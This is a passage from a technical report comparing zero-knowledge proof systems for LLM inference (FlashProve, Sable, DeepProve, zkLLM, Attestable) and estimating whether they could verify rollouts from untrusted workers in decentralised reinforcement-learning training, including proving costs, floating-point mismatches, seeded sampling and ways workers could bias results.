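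The criticism of zkLLM is too strong, because its protocol covers matrix multiplications, normalisation and activation functions as well as softmax. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports a zkLLM proving time of 388 seconds for a full LLaMA-2-7B inference, compared with 620 seconds in zkLLM's own tests. But Xia and colleagues found a serious gap in a refactored version of the public code, which doesn't tie the weight values to the claim, so a proof still passes after someone changes the weights. That code can be used to measure proving time, but it wouldn't detect that a worker had swapped the model.

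DeepProve's claim to be first is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues posted *zkAgent* in February 2026, nearly four months before *DeepProve* appeared on the same preprint server. *zkAgent* also covers everything from embedding lookup through the transformer to token selection, for an entire transcript.

Even among these systems, "end-to-end" can mean different things. DeepProve covers inference up to picking the highest-scoring token, while Sable can also prove random sampling and the stopping rule. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a proof of a full model, assembled from reusable proofs of single operations, and reports smaller proofs and faster checking than earlier work.

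### How cost grows with length

Proving time has three main parts. Work on the weights stays nearly constant, work on each token's intermediate values grows in proportion to the length, and work on attention scores grows with its square. For S tokens, the time is roughly

T(S) = a + bS + cS².

For short sequences, the first two parts dominate. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on Gemma 3 with a GPU, proving 64 tokens took 270 seconds, 256 took 509 and 1,024 took 1,278. These times fit a fixed 200 seconds or so plus a little over one second per token, so the average fell from 4.2 to 1.25 seconds per token as the sequence grew. Memory use on the host machine rose from 60 to 260 GB.

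In longer sequences, attention takes over. Solberg timed Sable on Qwen2.5-32B with one GPU, using one sequence of 4,096 tokens (92.5 seconds), four such sequences in one proof (253 seconds), and one sequence of 16,384 tokens (398 seconds). The last two cover the same number of tokens, but the single long sequence took 145 seconds more because each token attends to more of the others. Fitting the formula to the three timings gives this breakdown, with an extrapolation in the last row:

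| Length of one sequence | Fixed work (s) | Work per token, total (s) | Attention (s) | Total (s) | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 39 | 41 | 12 | 92.5 | 0.023 |
| 16,384 | 39 | 166 | 193 | 398 | 0.024 |
| 65,536 (extrapolated) | 39 | 663 | 3,093 | 3,795 | 0.058 |

The fit puts attention at 49% of the work for 16,384 tokens, which agrees with Solberg's statement that it is about half. Sable already uses the causal mask to skip almost half of the attention scores. This almost halves c, but attention work still grows with the square of the number of tokens, so sixteen times as many tokens need about 256 times as much attention work.

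Rollouts that are proved together share the fixed work. Four separate proofs of 4,096 tokens would take 370 seconds, 46% longer than the combined proof. Rollouts for one task seem well suited to this because they have the same prompt and usually the same policy. But Sable requires every answer in a batch to have the same length, and these rollouts rarely end at the same point. A trainer would have to sort them by length or change the protocol to allow padding.

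## How fast are the fastest provers of 2026?

In November 2026, a prover running on one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU reached about 110 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion parameters. Two years earlier, zkLLM reached 2.6 tokens per second on an older GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the new prover, FlashProve, with cryptographers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops proof systems for blockchains. Anthropic released the code as open source and, according to Constantin, described the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". In August, a start-up called Attestable had announced 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, also on one H100, but it has published much less about its system.

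### Fitting 400 billion parameters on one GPU

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 128 blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one of them. Every token also passes through shared weights. A token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, and the prover's work on each token grows with the number of parameters it uses.

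At 4 bits each, the weights fill about 200 GB, but the GPU has only 80 GB of memory. FlashProve keeps the weights in the host machine's main memory. It streams them through the GPU in layer-sized segments (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). One GPU is enough, but the machine also needs about 290 GB of main memory, which would exclude most of the consumer machines that could join INTELLECT-2.

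FlashProve relies on hash functions rather than elliptic curves, and Anthropic says this makes it secure against quantum computers.

### The commitment and its limit

Before the first proof, the provider commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment covers about 16 million requests. A customer downloads 6.5 MB once per commitment.

Zero knowledge requires the limit on requests, because each proof reveals some entries of the encoded weights, and enough entries would reveal the weights themselves. Suppose a provider hides the number 7 as the starting value of a line, 7 + ax, where a is random. One point on the line reveals nothing about the 7, but two points determine the line and therefore reveal it. A real encoding has many more random coefficients, but Song shows that any hash-based commitment that repeatedly opens the same encoding in public eventually uses them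 up.

Solberg's limit of 688,127 batches agrees with the figure of 16 million requests, because FlashProve's standard batch holds 24 requests and 688,127 × 24 is about 16.5 million. If the provider proved requests one at a time, the same commitment would cover only 688,127 requests.

A trainer would never reach this limit, but it would have to repeat the 39 minutes of work at every training step unless the verifier used the weights directly. FlashProve can prove about 250 requests in that time.

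### Batches of requests

FlashProve also proves finished text in one parallel pass. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the speeds from the project's performance guide, measured on one H100 with 24 CPU cores. The last two columns are calculated from those speeds for requests of 1,024 tokens each.

| Requests in batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch (s) | Time per request (s) |
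|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 | 59 |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 | 9.2 |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 | 8.3 |

The first two rows fit a fixed time of 52 seconds plus about 7 seconds per request. Mixture-of-experts models probably depend on batching more than other models. A single request of 1,024 tokens sends only about 8 tokens to each expert in a layer, but the prover still has to handle nearly all 400 billion weights. With 24 requests, each expert receives about 192 tokens. A batch of 64 is slightly faster, but according to the guide it is unreliable on 80 GB cards.

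The only earlier proof on the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or 51 seconds per token. FlashProve takes 0.009 seconds per token, about 5,700 times faster. Some of that gain may come from different hardware.

### Which tokens a proof certifies

A proof could certify every token in a reply or only the last one. If it certified only the last, FlashProve would be almost useless for rollouts, because an 800-token answer would need 800 proofs. A GPU that makes 24 proofs in 221 seconds would certify about one token every nine seconds.

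The descriptions of FlashProve suggest that the proof covers every token in a response. Anthropic describes proving that the committed model produced "each response", and Razzaq writes that the proof covers "those tokens". Certifying only one token would also save little work, because a pass over the finished text already computes the internal values at every position. Maverick's output layer, which turns these values into scores for about 202,000 possible tokens, has about 1 billion weights. Running this layer at only one position would remove only about 6% of the multiplications.

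The rate of 110 tokens per second includes prompt tokens, since 24 × 1,024 tokens in 221 seconds gives the published speed. If each request has a 224-token prompt and an 800-token answer, FlashProve proves about 87 answer tokens per second.

The 1,024-token limit also covers the prompt and answer together, which rules out long reasoning and most agent transcripts. A worker can't avoid the limit by splitting a long rollout, because attention at token 1,025 uses values from all the tokens before it. A second proof would need those values as inputs, along with evidence that they were correct. The limit is specific to this prototype, since Sable has proved a single sequence of 16,384 tokens.

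FlashProve supports greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, and decoding with a fixed random seed. Greedy decoding would make all the rollouts for a task identical, so they would give GRPO no training signal. A trainer would therefore need the fixed-seed mode, with seeds that the worker can't choose.

### Checking a proof

A proof for one 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, several thousand times the size of the text. The proofs for a batch of 24 requests total 451 MB. If a thousand workers each sent a batch of proofs every 221 seconds, the trainer would receive about 2 GB of proofs per second.

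The verifier doesn't need a GPU or the model's weights. Checking a proof takes 21 seconds on one CPU thread and 17 seconds on 24, so a trainer with many proofs should run a separate check on each thread. If memory allows, 24 threads could then check 24 proofs in about 21 seconds.

Even so, checking a proof may cost the trainer more than recomputing the rollout. Anthropic's baseline vLLM deployment needed about 0.13 GPU-seconds for 1,024 tokens. Checking the proof is therefore cheaper only if an hour on an H100 costs more than about 160 times as much as an hour on a CPU thread. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour and a thread for 4 cents, the ratio is 75, and the trainer pays about twice as much to check the proof as to run the model again.

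### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove the main security guarantees: completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean. The Lean proofs establish that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The C++ verifier gave the same result as the slow one on every test proof, but testing can miss a malformed proof that only the C++ verifier would accept.

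Pogorelec reports other gaps. The protocol exists as a paper, a Lean description and running code, and the team doesn't promise that all three match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements to check that they express the intended guarantees, so Anthropic provides an interactive tool for browsing them. The prover isn't formally verified. This last gap is the least serious for a trainer, because a faulty prover can fail to produce a valid proof or leak information about the weights, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

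The formal guarantees also don't fully cover the fast mode. According to Song, the Lean proofs establish soundness and zero knowledge for single requests, but the team has not yet formalised zero knowledge for batches. A single request runs at 17 tokens per second, so a provider that wants secret weights and the fully formalised guarantee gets less than a sixth of the headline speed. A trainer doesn't need zero knowledge but would still want a formal proof of soundness for batches.

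### Seventy times slower than what?

Anthropic reports that FlashProve's proving overhead is 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference. It compared the prover with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. The prover used the public 4-bit weights, while vLLM ran the model in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Pogorelec reports an overhead of about 72 times across runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

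Song, citing FlashProve's technical report, says the baseline is prefill time, while Constantin describes it as running the model normally, which would include slow decoding. The speeds support Song's description. A batch takes the prover 221 seconds, so an overhead of 72 means vLLM used about 3.1 GPU-seconds for the same 24,576 tokens. That is 8,000 tokens per second per GPU, or 64,000 on all eight. To decode at that rate, the eight GPUs would have to serve at least 950 sequences at once, even if they read the weights at their full memory speed.

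A better-tuned baseline would raise the overhead. Each token takes about 34 billion arithmetic operations, so generating 8,000 tokens per second takes 272 trillion operations per second, only 14% of an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The rise in overhead from 72 to 94 under heavier load also suggests that vLLM had capacity to spare. Since no baseline can exceed the hardware's peak, the overhead on this GPU can't be more than about 520. The table shows how FlashProve's overhead at 111 tokens per second depends on the baseline. The decoding speed in the first row is only an example.

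| Baseline for Llama 4 Maverick | Tokens per second per H100 | Proving overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding, if a worker reaches this speed | 1,000 | 9 |
| Anthropic's vLLM test, across runs | 8,000 | 72 |
| Anthropic's vLLM test, heaviest load | 10,500 | 94 |
| Prefill at half of peak 8-bit speed | 29,100 | 262 |
| Prefill at full peak 8-bit speed | 58,200 | 523 |

Decoding baselines vary even more. Song measured vLLM running Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on a consumer GPU at 356 tokens per second for one sequence and 8,468 for 32 sequences at once. On the same GPU, an early version of FlashProve-Next, which checks only a random sample of the computation, took 3,878 seconds to prove a 126-token response. Song reports an overhead of about 1,009 times, relative to a simple reference program that took 3.84 seconds to run the model. The overhead of the same proof would be about 11,000 times relative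 to vLLM with one sequence, and about 260,000 times with 32.

The right baseline for the worker's proving time is decoding, but for the trainer, which could recompute the rollout instead, it is a well-tuned prefill. With FlashProve, proving might take around ten times as much GPU time as decoding, and it would take 70 to a few hundred times as much as the trainer's recomputation. These ratios exclude the prover's 24 CPU cores.

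zkLLM took over 2,000 times as long as a prefill running at half of an A100's peak 16-bit speed, while FlashProve takes about 130 times as long as a prefill running at half of an H100's. That is about a 17-fold improvement, less than a comparison of 2,000 with 72 would suggest. Statements that proving takes thousands of times as long as inference are therefore out of date for the best systems.

### Attestable

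Attestable launched on 11 August 2026 with $20 million in seed funding. The company said that people had thought practical zero-knowledge proofs of inference were impossible, and that it had solved the problem. Xia and colleagues list its reported speed for Google's Gemma 4 31B as 53 tokens per second at batch size one, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. They label the source a vendor's blog post.

At batch size one, FlashProve reaches only 17 tokens per second, but this figure and Attestable's may describe very different workloads. Attestable accepts contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, and one sequence of that length spreads the work on the weights over as many tokens as about 16 FlashProve requests. If Attestable measured its speed on long sequences, FlashProve's batched speed is the fairer comparison.

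The models also differ in size. Multiplying tokens per second by the number of parameters each token uses roughly adjusts for this. The table assumes that Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for every token, and it includes Sable's run with four 4,096-token sequences.

| System | GPU | Parameters used per token (billions) | Tokens per second | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | A100 | 13 | 2.6 | 34 |
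| FlashProve, batch of 1 | H100 | 17 | 17 | 290 |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | H100 | 17 | 111 | 1,890 |
| Attestable | H100 | 31 | 53 | 1,640 |
| Sable | one GPU | 32 | 65 | 2,080 |

By this measure, the three systems from 2026 are within about 30% of one another when FlashProve runs in batches. Compared with prefill at half of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, Attestable's overhead would be about 300, close to FlashProve's 262. Attestable's claim is therefore plausible, since other teams later published similar speeds.

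Outsiders have little other evidence. According to noze, Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results and describes the 16,000-token window and the need to convert matrix multiplications to integers as temporary limitations. As of 12 August, the company had released no code or sample proofs and had not said which proof system it uses. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how likely a false proof is to pass, or change a weight and test whether the verifier rejects the proof. Xia and colleagues could find the fault in the refactored zkLLM code only because that code was public.

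## Does a proof of inference cover what reinforcement learning needs?

A proof of inference shows that committed weights, run in a stated arithmetic on a given input, produce a given output. A trainer also needs the weights to belong to the current policy, the arithmetic to match what the worker ran, and the tokens to be a fair random draw that the worker did not pick from many attempts. Every algorithm needs a true reward, and some also need the probability of every token.

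### What the statement fixes

In *Sable*, Solberg defines the public statement to contain the weight commitment, the prompt, the generated tokens, the decoding settings (temperature, maximum length and stop tokens) and a nonce (a random 256-bit value from the client). The verifier also needs a digest of every constant outside the weights, such as rounding shifts and lookup tables. This digest must not come from the prover, because the prover could then choose the tables. A trainer can compute both the commitment and the digest from its own checkpoint.

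A proof of inference from an old checkpoint can still be valid, so the trainer has to check that the commitment in each proof matches that of a policy version it still accepts.

Some rollouts are generated by more than one version of the model. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe how JetBrains trained a coding model with 12 billion parameters. New weights could arrive during a rollout, and the generating machines then recomputed their stored attention values and continued with the new policy. Two proofs could cover such a rollout. If the switch came after token 6,000 of 10,000, one proof would cover the old policy's computation over the first 6,000 tokens. The other would cover the new policy's computation over all 10,000 but check token choices only after the switch. Together they would cover 16,000 positions, 60% more than for a rollout of the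 same length from one version. The trainer would also have to set the switching point, because otherwise a worker could try many and keep the continuation it preferred.

### Why an honest worker's tokens can fail

Most provers cover an integer version of the model, while workers usually serve it in a floating-point format, where the order of additions can change the result. INTELLECT-2's workers used BF16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes these discrepancies smaller but doesn't remove them.

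The order of addition can change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that outputs vary even with greedy decoding on one's own hardware. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced most of this variation to batch size, the number of sequences processed at once. A different batch size changes the shape of the matrices, and the software may then choose another kernel (a GPU routine) that splits the sums differently. The circuits in different GPU generations also group additions differently. Cankaya got identical bits every time when the hardware model, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were fixed, except with a few kernels for integer-quantised weights. In those kernels, processor threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

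These differences are small, but the gap between a floating-point model and its integer version is much larger. Solberg compared *Sable*'s integer models with the BF16 originals on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Model | Greedy token differs from BF16 | Increase in perplexity | MMLU loss (points) | GSM8K loss (points) |
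|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.7% of positions | 8.3% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.6% | 6.6% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.3% | 1.9% | 1.6 | 1.4 |

A model's own text is probably more predictable to it than Wikipedia is, so the BF16 and integer versions should disagree less often on rollouts. But even if each position had only an independent 1% chance of disagreement, a greedy 1,000-token rollout would match throughout only about once in 23,000 attempts. Sampling with a shared random number has the same problem. If the first token in the vocabulary has a probability of 0.904 in the BF16 model and 0.896 in the integer model, a random number of 0.900 selects that token in the first model but a different one in the second, and an honest worker can't produce a valid proof of its own text.

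### Making the two models agree

The worker can avoid the mismatch by generating with the integer model, as *Sable* requires, but the trainer then has to accept rollouts from a slightly different policy. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the BF16 version, and answers in that style were correct less often. One version's rewards may therefore be a poor guide to how the other would behave. More precision reduces the difference between the versions but increases proving time. Solberg found that using 12 bits instead of 8 for two of the quantities in attention removed 37% of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg estimates that a provable version would take 1.3 times as long to prove at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long at 16,384.

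An integer model can also be undefined on some inputs, because a value may leave the range that the proof allows. None of the roughly 297,000 WikiText-2 tokens caused this in any of the three models. But training changes the weights, so a trainer would have to keep checking that the ranges still suit the policy.

Batch-invariant kernels make floating-point results repeatable by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for Thinking Machines Lab's version, while DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the kernels in its V4 models. Cankaya's alternative keeps the existing kernels and records the batch size, one extra integer, at each forward pass. A checker can then reproduce every bit, and Cankaya built a CPU program that does this for several kinds of Nvidia GPU. But prefill and decode also round differently, so a single prefill would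 not necessarily reproduce the bits of a decoded rollout.

Repeatable floating-point arithmetic is more useful to a trainer that reruns the model than to a prover. Sum-check can prove a matrix product with little work because each entry is an exact sum. But an A100 adds eight BF16 products at a time to a running total and truncates the result. For 1,000 tokens and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, about 2.1 billion truncations would each need a check, while sum-check needs only about 21 million steps to prove the exact product.

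*FlashProve-Next* instead lets the worker serve the model in its usual floating-point format and checks that each operation's result is close enough to the exact one. Song shows that the allowed error must depend on the size of the inputs rather than being a fixed percentage of the result. For example, adding 256 and −255 gives 1, but a relative rounding error of 1/256 in each input can change the answer by about 2. Each check starts from the values that the worker's machine actually used, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, this method wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix operations.

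*FlashProve-Next* tests only a random sample of operations and token choices, and its default guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation or half of the tokens break the rules. Lowering both thresholds to 10% multiplies the proving work by about 6.6, and a worker could still replace 99 tokens of a 1,000-token rollout without reaching the threshold. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money, and explicitly excludes small output changes by a provider that has run the full computation. A worker trying to sabotage training might make such changes.

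### Fixing the random draws

Reinforcement learning needs varied rollouts, so the proof must cover random sampling. *Sable* derives a seed by hashing the client's nonce together with the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings. It then hashes the seed with each token's position to get a random number u between 0 and 2³⁰ − 1. If token j has whole-number weight pⱼ and all the weights add up to Z, the model calculates

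w = ⌊uZ / 2³⁰⌋

and selects the token whose stretch of the cumulative weights contains w. The prover shows that each of these steps is correct. Tokens less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely token get a weight of zero, so the policy can never try them.

Once the trainer has fixed the weights, prompt, settings and nonce, only one rollout is valid. If a worker could instead choose u separately for each token, it could produce any sequence whose tokens all have non-zero probability, including a solution copied from a dataset. If it could choose only one seed per rollout, it could still generate rollouts until one suited it. Finding a behaviour that appears in one rollout in 1,000 would take about 1,000 attempts, and the proof would still be valid.

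The trainer can derive each nonce from a secret, the training step, the task and the rollout's number. *Sable* gives every sequence in a batch different random numbers even under one nonce, so sixteen rollouts for the same task need not be identical. But the seed also depends on the order of the prompts in the batch, so the trainer must fix that order. Otherwise, a worker with eight different prompts could choose from 40,320 seeds by rearranging them.

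Jaghouar and colleagues used seeds to assign tasks but not to fix the token draws. They calculated each task seed from the worker's address, the training step and the number of rollouts the worker had already submitted for that step. A worker therefore couldn't pick tasks freely, but someone who controlled several addresses could calculate each one's tasks in advance and use only the addresses with easy tasks.

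Seeded sampling takes little extra time, reducing decoding throughput by 3.8% to 7.2% in Song's measurements of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. However, the provider chooses one of the nonces in Song's scheme and may try several, which a trainer would have to forbid. FlashProve is further from what a trainer needs because it doesn't check sampling. Although Anthropic describes proving that a model produced each response, Solberg writes that the default proof checks only one token, the greedy continuation of the text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser rule, but it doesn't check sampling either. FlashProve's published speed therefore doesn't show how fast sampled rollouts could be proved.

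### Can the proof supply token probabilities?

Methods that fine-tune the policy on its successful rollouts need only the text. GRPO and related algorithms also need token probabilities, which the trainer can often calculate itself, as INTELLECT-2's trainer did.

Kojic and colleagues used probabilities from the generating machines as well. In their mixture-of-experts model, the training software and the serving software sometimes sent the same token to different experts, so the two gave different probabilities with the same weights. For each token, the trainer calculated

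ρ = (probability in the training software) / (probability in the serving software).

It multiplied the token's contribution to the update by ρ if ρ lay between 0.5 and 5, and otherwise dropped the token. A dishonest worker could exploit this rule by misreporting probabilities, without changing the rollout's text. Suppose both programs give a token a probability of 0.20, so ρ is 1. If the worker reports 0.05, ρ becomes 4 and the token counts four times as much. If it reports 0.02, ρ becomes 10 and the trainer drops the token.

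*Sable*'s statement doesn't include probabilities, and Song leaves them out of the first version of *FlashProve-Next*. Adding them to *Sable* should take little work, because the proof already covers the chosen token's weight and the total Z. The prover could make both numbers public, and the trainer would divide the weight by Z and take the logarithm. Since the integer model samples with these same weights, the ratio would be the probability with which it drew the token, apart from a tiny error due to the 30-bit random number. A trainer that updates a BF16 policy could then correct for the difference between the two models without running the integer model itself.

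### Submitting only some of the rollouts

Fixed seeds stop a worker from replacing a rollout, but the worker can still fail to send one. Solberg notes that a server could refuse requests until it receives a favorable nonce, and suggests counting refusals or sending nonces only to servers that have committed to answer. In a permissionless network, machines go offline for ordinary reasons, so a missing rollout doesn't prove that a worker cheated.

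The trainer can prevent the bias by giving the missing rollout's nonce to another worker. Suppose a worker answers four of sixteen attempts correctly and withholds the twelve failures. If the trainer requests twelve replacements with new nonces, about three will be correct, and the group will appear to have about seven successes. If the trainer reuses the old nonces, an honest worker running the integer model must reproduce the same twelve failures. With ordinary floating-point generation, the second worker's text could differ from the first's, and some of the bias would return.

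Trainers also discard rollouts for good reasons. Kojic and colleagues generated about 1.5 times as many as they needed and dropped groups in which every reward was the same. A trainer can apply this filter once a group is complete, but if a worker applied it, the worker could hide other choices about which rollouts to discard. Deadlines also bias the training data, even when workers are honest. Long rollouts finish later and take longer to prove, so a trainer that uses whatever arrives first will train on too many short ones.

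### Rewards and tool calls

The forward pass ends with text, and another program usually assigns the reward. INTELLECT-2's validators checked that workers' reported rewards fell within fixed limits, but a false reward of 1 would pass. For mathematics problems, the trainer can compare the final answer with the known one. Testing code takes more computing and requires a secure environment. Kojic and colleagues ran these tests on separate services, along with mathematics checkers and a language model that judged free-form answers. If a trainer left such work to untrusted machines, it would need proof that the test program ran correctly on the right tests. It would also need a proof of inference for the judge model, with a commitment to that model's weights.

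Tool replies enter the rollout partway through, and a proof of the policy's forward pass treats them as input, so it remains valid whatever they contain. A worker could insert a false report that all tests had passed, and the policy would still have produced the text that follows. The separate proofs that Wang and colleagues attach to tool replies would rule this out. But a proof that a reply came from a particular server doesn't show that the reply is true, and Song excludes the truth of tool outputs. Tools with memory, such as a calendar or a file system, would also need evidence that each reply follows from the earlier calls.

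If the trainer runs the tools itself, it can check every reply in the transcript against its own log and needs no proof of the replies. But the policy then has to wait for the network at each call, and Mellum 2's rollouts could have up to 10 turns. The log must include every call, because search results and flaky test results can change between attempts, so a worker could otherwise repeat a call until it got a reply it preferred.

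## How many tokens does reinforcement learning generate, and what would proving them cost?

Four numbers determine how much text a training run generates: the training steps U, the prompts per step P, the rollouts per prompt G, and the average rollout length L. The total is

N = U × P × G × L.

A run with 500 steps, 128 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and 4,000 tokens per rollout generates 2,048 rollouts and 8.2 million tokens per step, or about 4.1 billion tokens in total.

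Workers generate more than this if the trainer discards some of their output. Kojic and colleagues generated about 1.5 times as many rollouts as they needed, and at that rate the same run would generate 6.1 billion tokens. The trainer could avoid a third of the proving by dropping groups with identical rewards before it asks for proofs. But a worker could then keep a task out of the training data by sending sixteen fake failures for it, because the trainer would drop the group unchecked.

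### Estimates for three runs

*RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the GPU time for each run in which three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics problems, with generation and training sharing one pool of GPUs. It puts generation at 70–80% of the time in typical runs of this kind. Inference workers also supplied most of the compute in INTELLECT-2.

Generating rollouts takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, even though it needs less arithmetic than training on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six because training also computes how each weight affected the result. But decoding leaves much of a GPU's processing capacity unused. A few very long rollouts make this worse when training requires fresh rollouts, because most of the GPUs sit idle until the longest ones finish.

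The table assumes that generation took 75% of the time and that each GPU averaged between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens per second while generating. The first column of figures comes from Yao and colleagues, and the other two are calculated.

| Model | Whole run (GPU-days) | Generation (GPU-days) | Tokens generated (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 23 | 2.0–5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.1 | 74 | 6.4–19 |
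| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 112 | 84 | 7.3–22 |

The run with the smallest model allows a rough check, because it had 500 steps and a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts prompts, and each prompt had 16 rollouts of 4,000 tokens, the total is 4.1 billion tokens, the same as in the first example and near the middle of the range. If it counts single rollouts of the same length, the total is 256 million. Each GPU would then have generated about 130 tokens per second, which is very slow for a model this small, so the batch size more likely counts prompts.

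These are small runs. One with 1,000 steps, 4,096 rollouts per step and 10,000 tokens per rollout would generate 41 billion tokens.

### Proving a billion tokens

If a prover handles s tokens per second, and committing to one version of the policy takes c seconds, the total proving time is

T = N/s + Vc,

where V is the number of policy versions that generate rollouts. The first term is usually much larger. At FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second, a billion tokens take 9.1 million seconds, or about 2,500 hours on one H100. At 1,024 tokens per proof, there would be about 977,000 proofs, which would fill 18 TB and take 5,700 hours to check on single CPU threads.

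This calculation assumes that a proof certifies every token it covers, but FlashProve's default mode certifies only one. If every generated token needed its own proof, proving a billion tokens would take 2.6 million H100-hours. The proofs would fill about 19 petabytes, and checking them would take 5.8 million thread-hours.

The optional mode that checks every token of a reply avoids this. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of the technical report, reports that this mode took no measurable extra time in the team's test. The rate of 110 tokens per second therefore holds for whole replies, but it includes prompt tokens. The rate for reply tokens alone was 39.1 per second, which implies about 363 reply tokens in each 1,024-token request. At that rate, a billion generated tokens would take 7,100 H100-hours. Prompts for mathematics problems are usually shorter.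 With a 200-token prompt and an 824-token answer, a billion generated tokens would take about 3,100 H100-hours.

This mode doesn't check random sampling, so it proves less than a trainer needs. *Sable* covers sampling, and its speed on a 32-billion-parameter model implies that proving a billion tokens would take about 4,300 GPU-hours in sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 6,700 in sequences of 16,384. These estimates are better than FlashProve's for rollouts of several thousand tokens, because FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens.

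The next table applies the same calculation to other provers. DeepProve's rates come from Gailly and colleagues, and its proof sizes and checking times come from Lagrange's published figures for 512-token sequences. VerInf is an open-source system that proved a 1,000-token pass of Llama 4 Maverick on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer. According to 孙's summary, its proof is 93.6 GB and takes 17.7 hours to check on 20 CPU cores. All totals exclude weight commitments.

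| Prover | Model | Proving machine | Proving time (machine-hours) | Proof data | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17B parameters in use | one H100 | 2,500 | 18 TB | 5,700 thread-hours |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | one A100 | 109,000 | 92 GB | 540 hours |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124M | CPU server | 96,000 | 22 TB | 710 hours |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270M | CPU server | 194,000 | 55 TB | 2,300 hours |
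| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | DGX Spark | 14 million | 94,000 TB | 354 million core-hours |

zkLLM takes 43 times as long as FlashProve, but its proofs are 200 times smaller. Small proofs aren't necessarily quick to check, however. zkLLM's verifier took 3.95 seconds for 2,048 tokens, about eleven times as long as an A100 running at half its peak speed would need for the prefill. DeepProve's fastest set-up, which spreads the work over several machines, reaches 1,855 tokens per minute. It would need just over a year for a billion tokens, and even GPT-2 is far smaller than any policy in the runs above.

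The same prices look reasonable for occasional use. According to 孙, Anthropic suggests that a company could prove, before releasing code, that a model had spent at least a million tokens searching it for vulnerabilities and found none. Proving a million tokens takes about 2.5 H100-hours, which costs less than $10 at $3 an hour. A single reinforcement-learning run needs thousands of times as many tokens.

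### What proofs would add to the three runs

The best provers of 2026 cover different models, but each proves roughly 2,000 tokens per second divided by the billions of parameters the model uses per token. If this held for smaller models, a prover would handle 500 tokens per second for a 4-billion-parameter policy, 250 for an 8-billion-parameter one, and about 670 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token.

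At these rates, proving all the rollouts would take 45 to 135 GPU-days for the 4-billion-parameter model, 290 to 880 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 130 to 380 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The full training runs took 30, 98 and 112 GPU-days respectively, so proofs would add about one to nine times the GPU time of the run itself.

The true figures are probably higher, because provers are less efficient on small models. When zkLLM proved a model with 2.7 billion parameters, its speed multiplied by model size was less than half what it was at 13 billion. Yao and colleagues also allowed responses of up to 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, and at such lengths attention would slow the prover further. The multiples are also low because the GPUs generate text slowly in this kind of run. If better scheduling sped up generation, the run would take less time but the proving would not, so the multiples would rise.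 Yao and colleagues introduced a new training method that cut the 8-billion-parameter run from 98.1 to 57.5 GPU-days. Proving its rollouts would take many times the 40.6 GPU-days saved.

The gap between proving and decoding is even wider when generation is very efficient. NVIDIA reports that a server with its Blackwell GPUs can generate 72,000 tokens per second with Llama 4 Maverick. At that speed, a billion tokens take less than four hours, or about 31 GPU-hours if the server has eight GPUs. FlashProve's 2,500 H100-hours are about 80 times as many. Running the prover on Blackwell GPUs would narrow the gap, because they are faster than H100s. Still, the figure suggests that proving takes only ten times as much compute as decoding when workers decode fairly slowly. Consumer hardware and long rollouts both tend to slow decoding.

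### Rerunning the model instead

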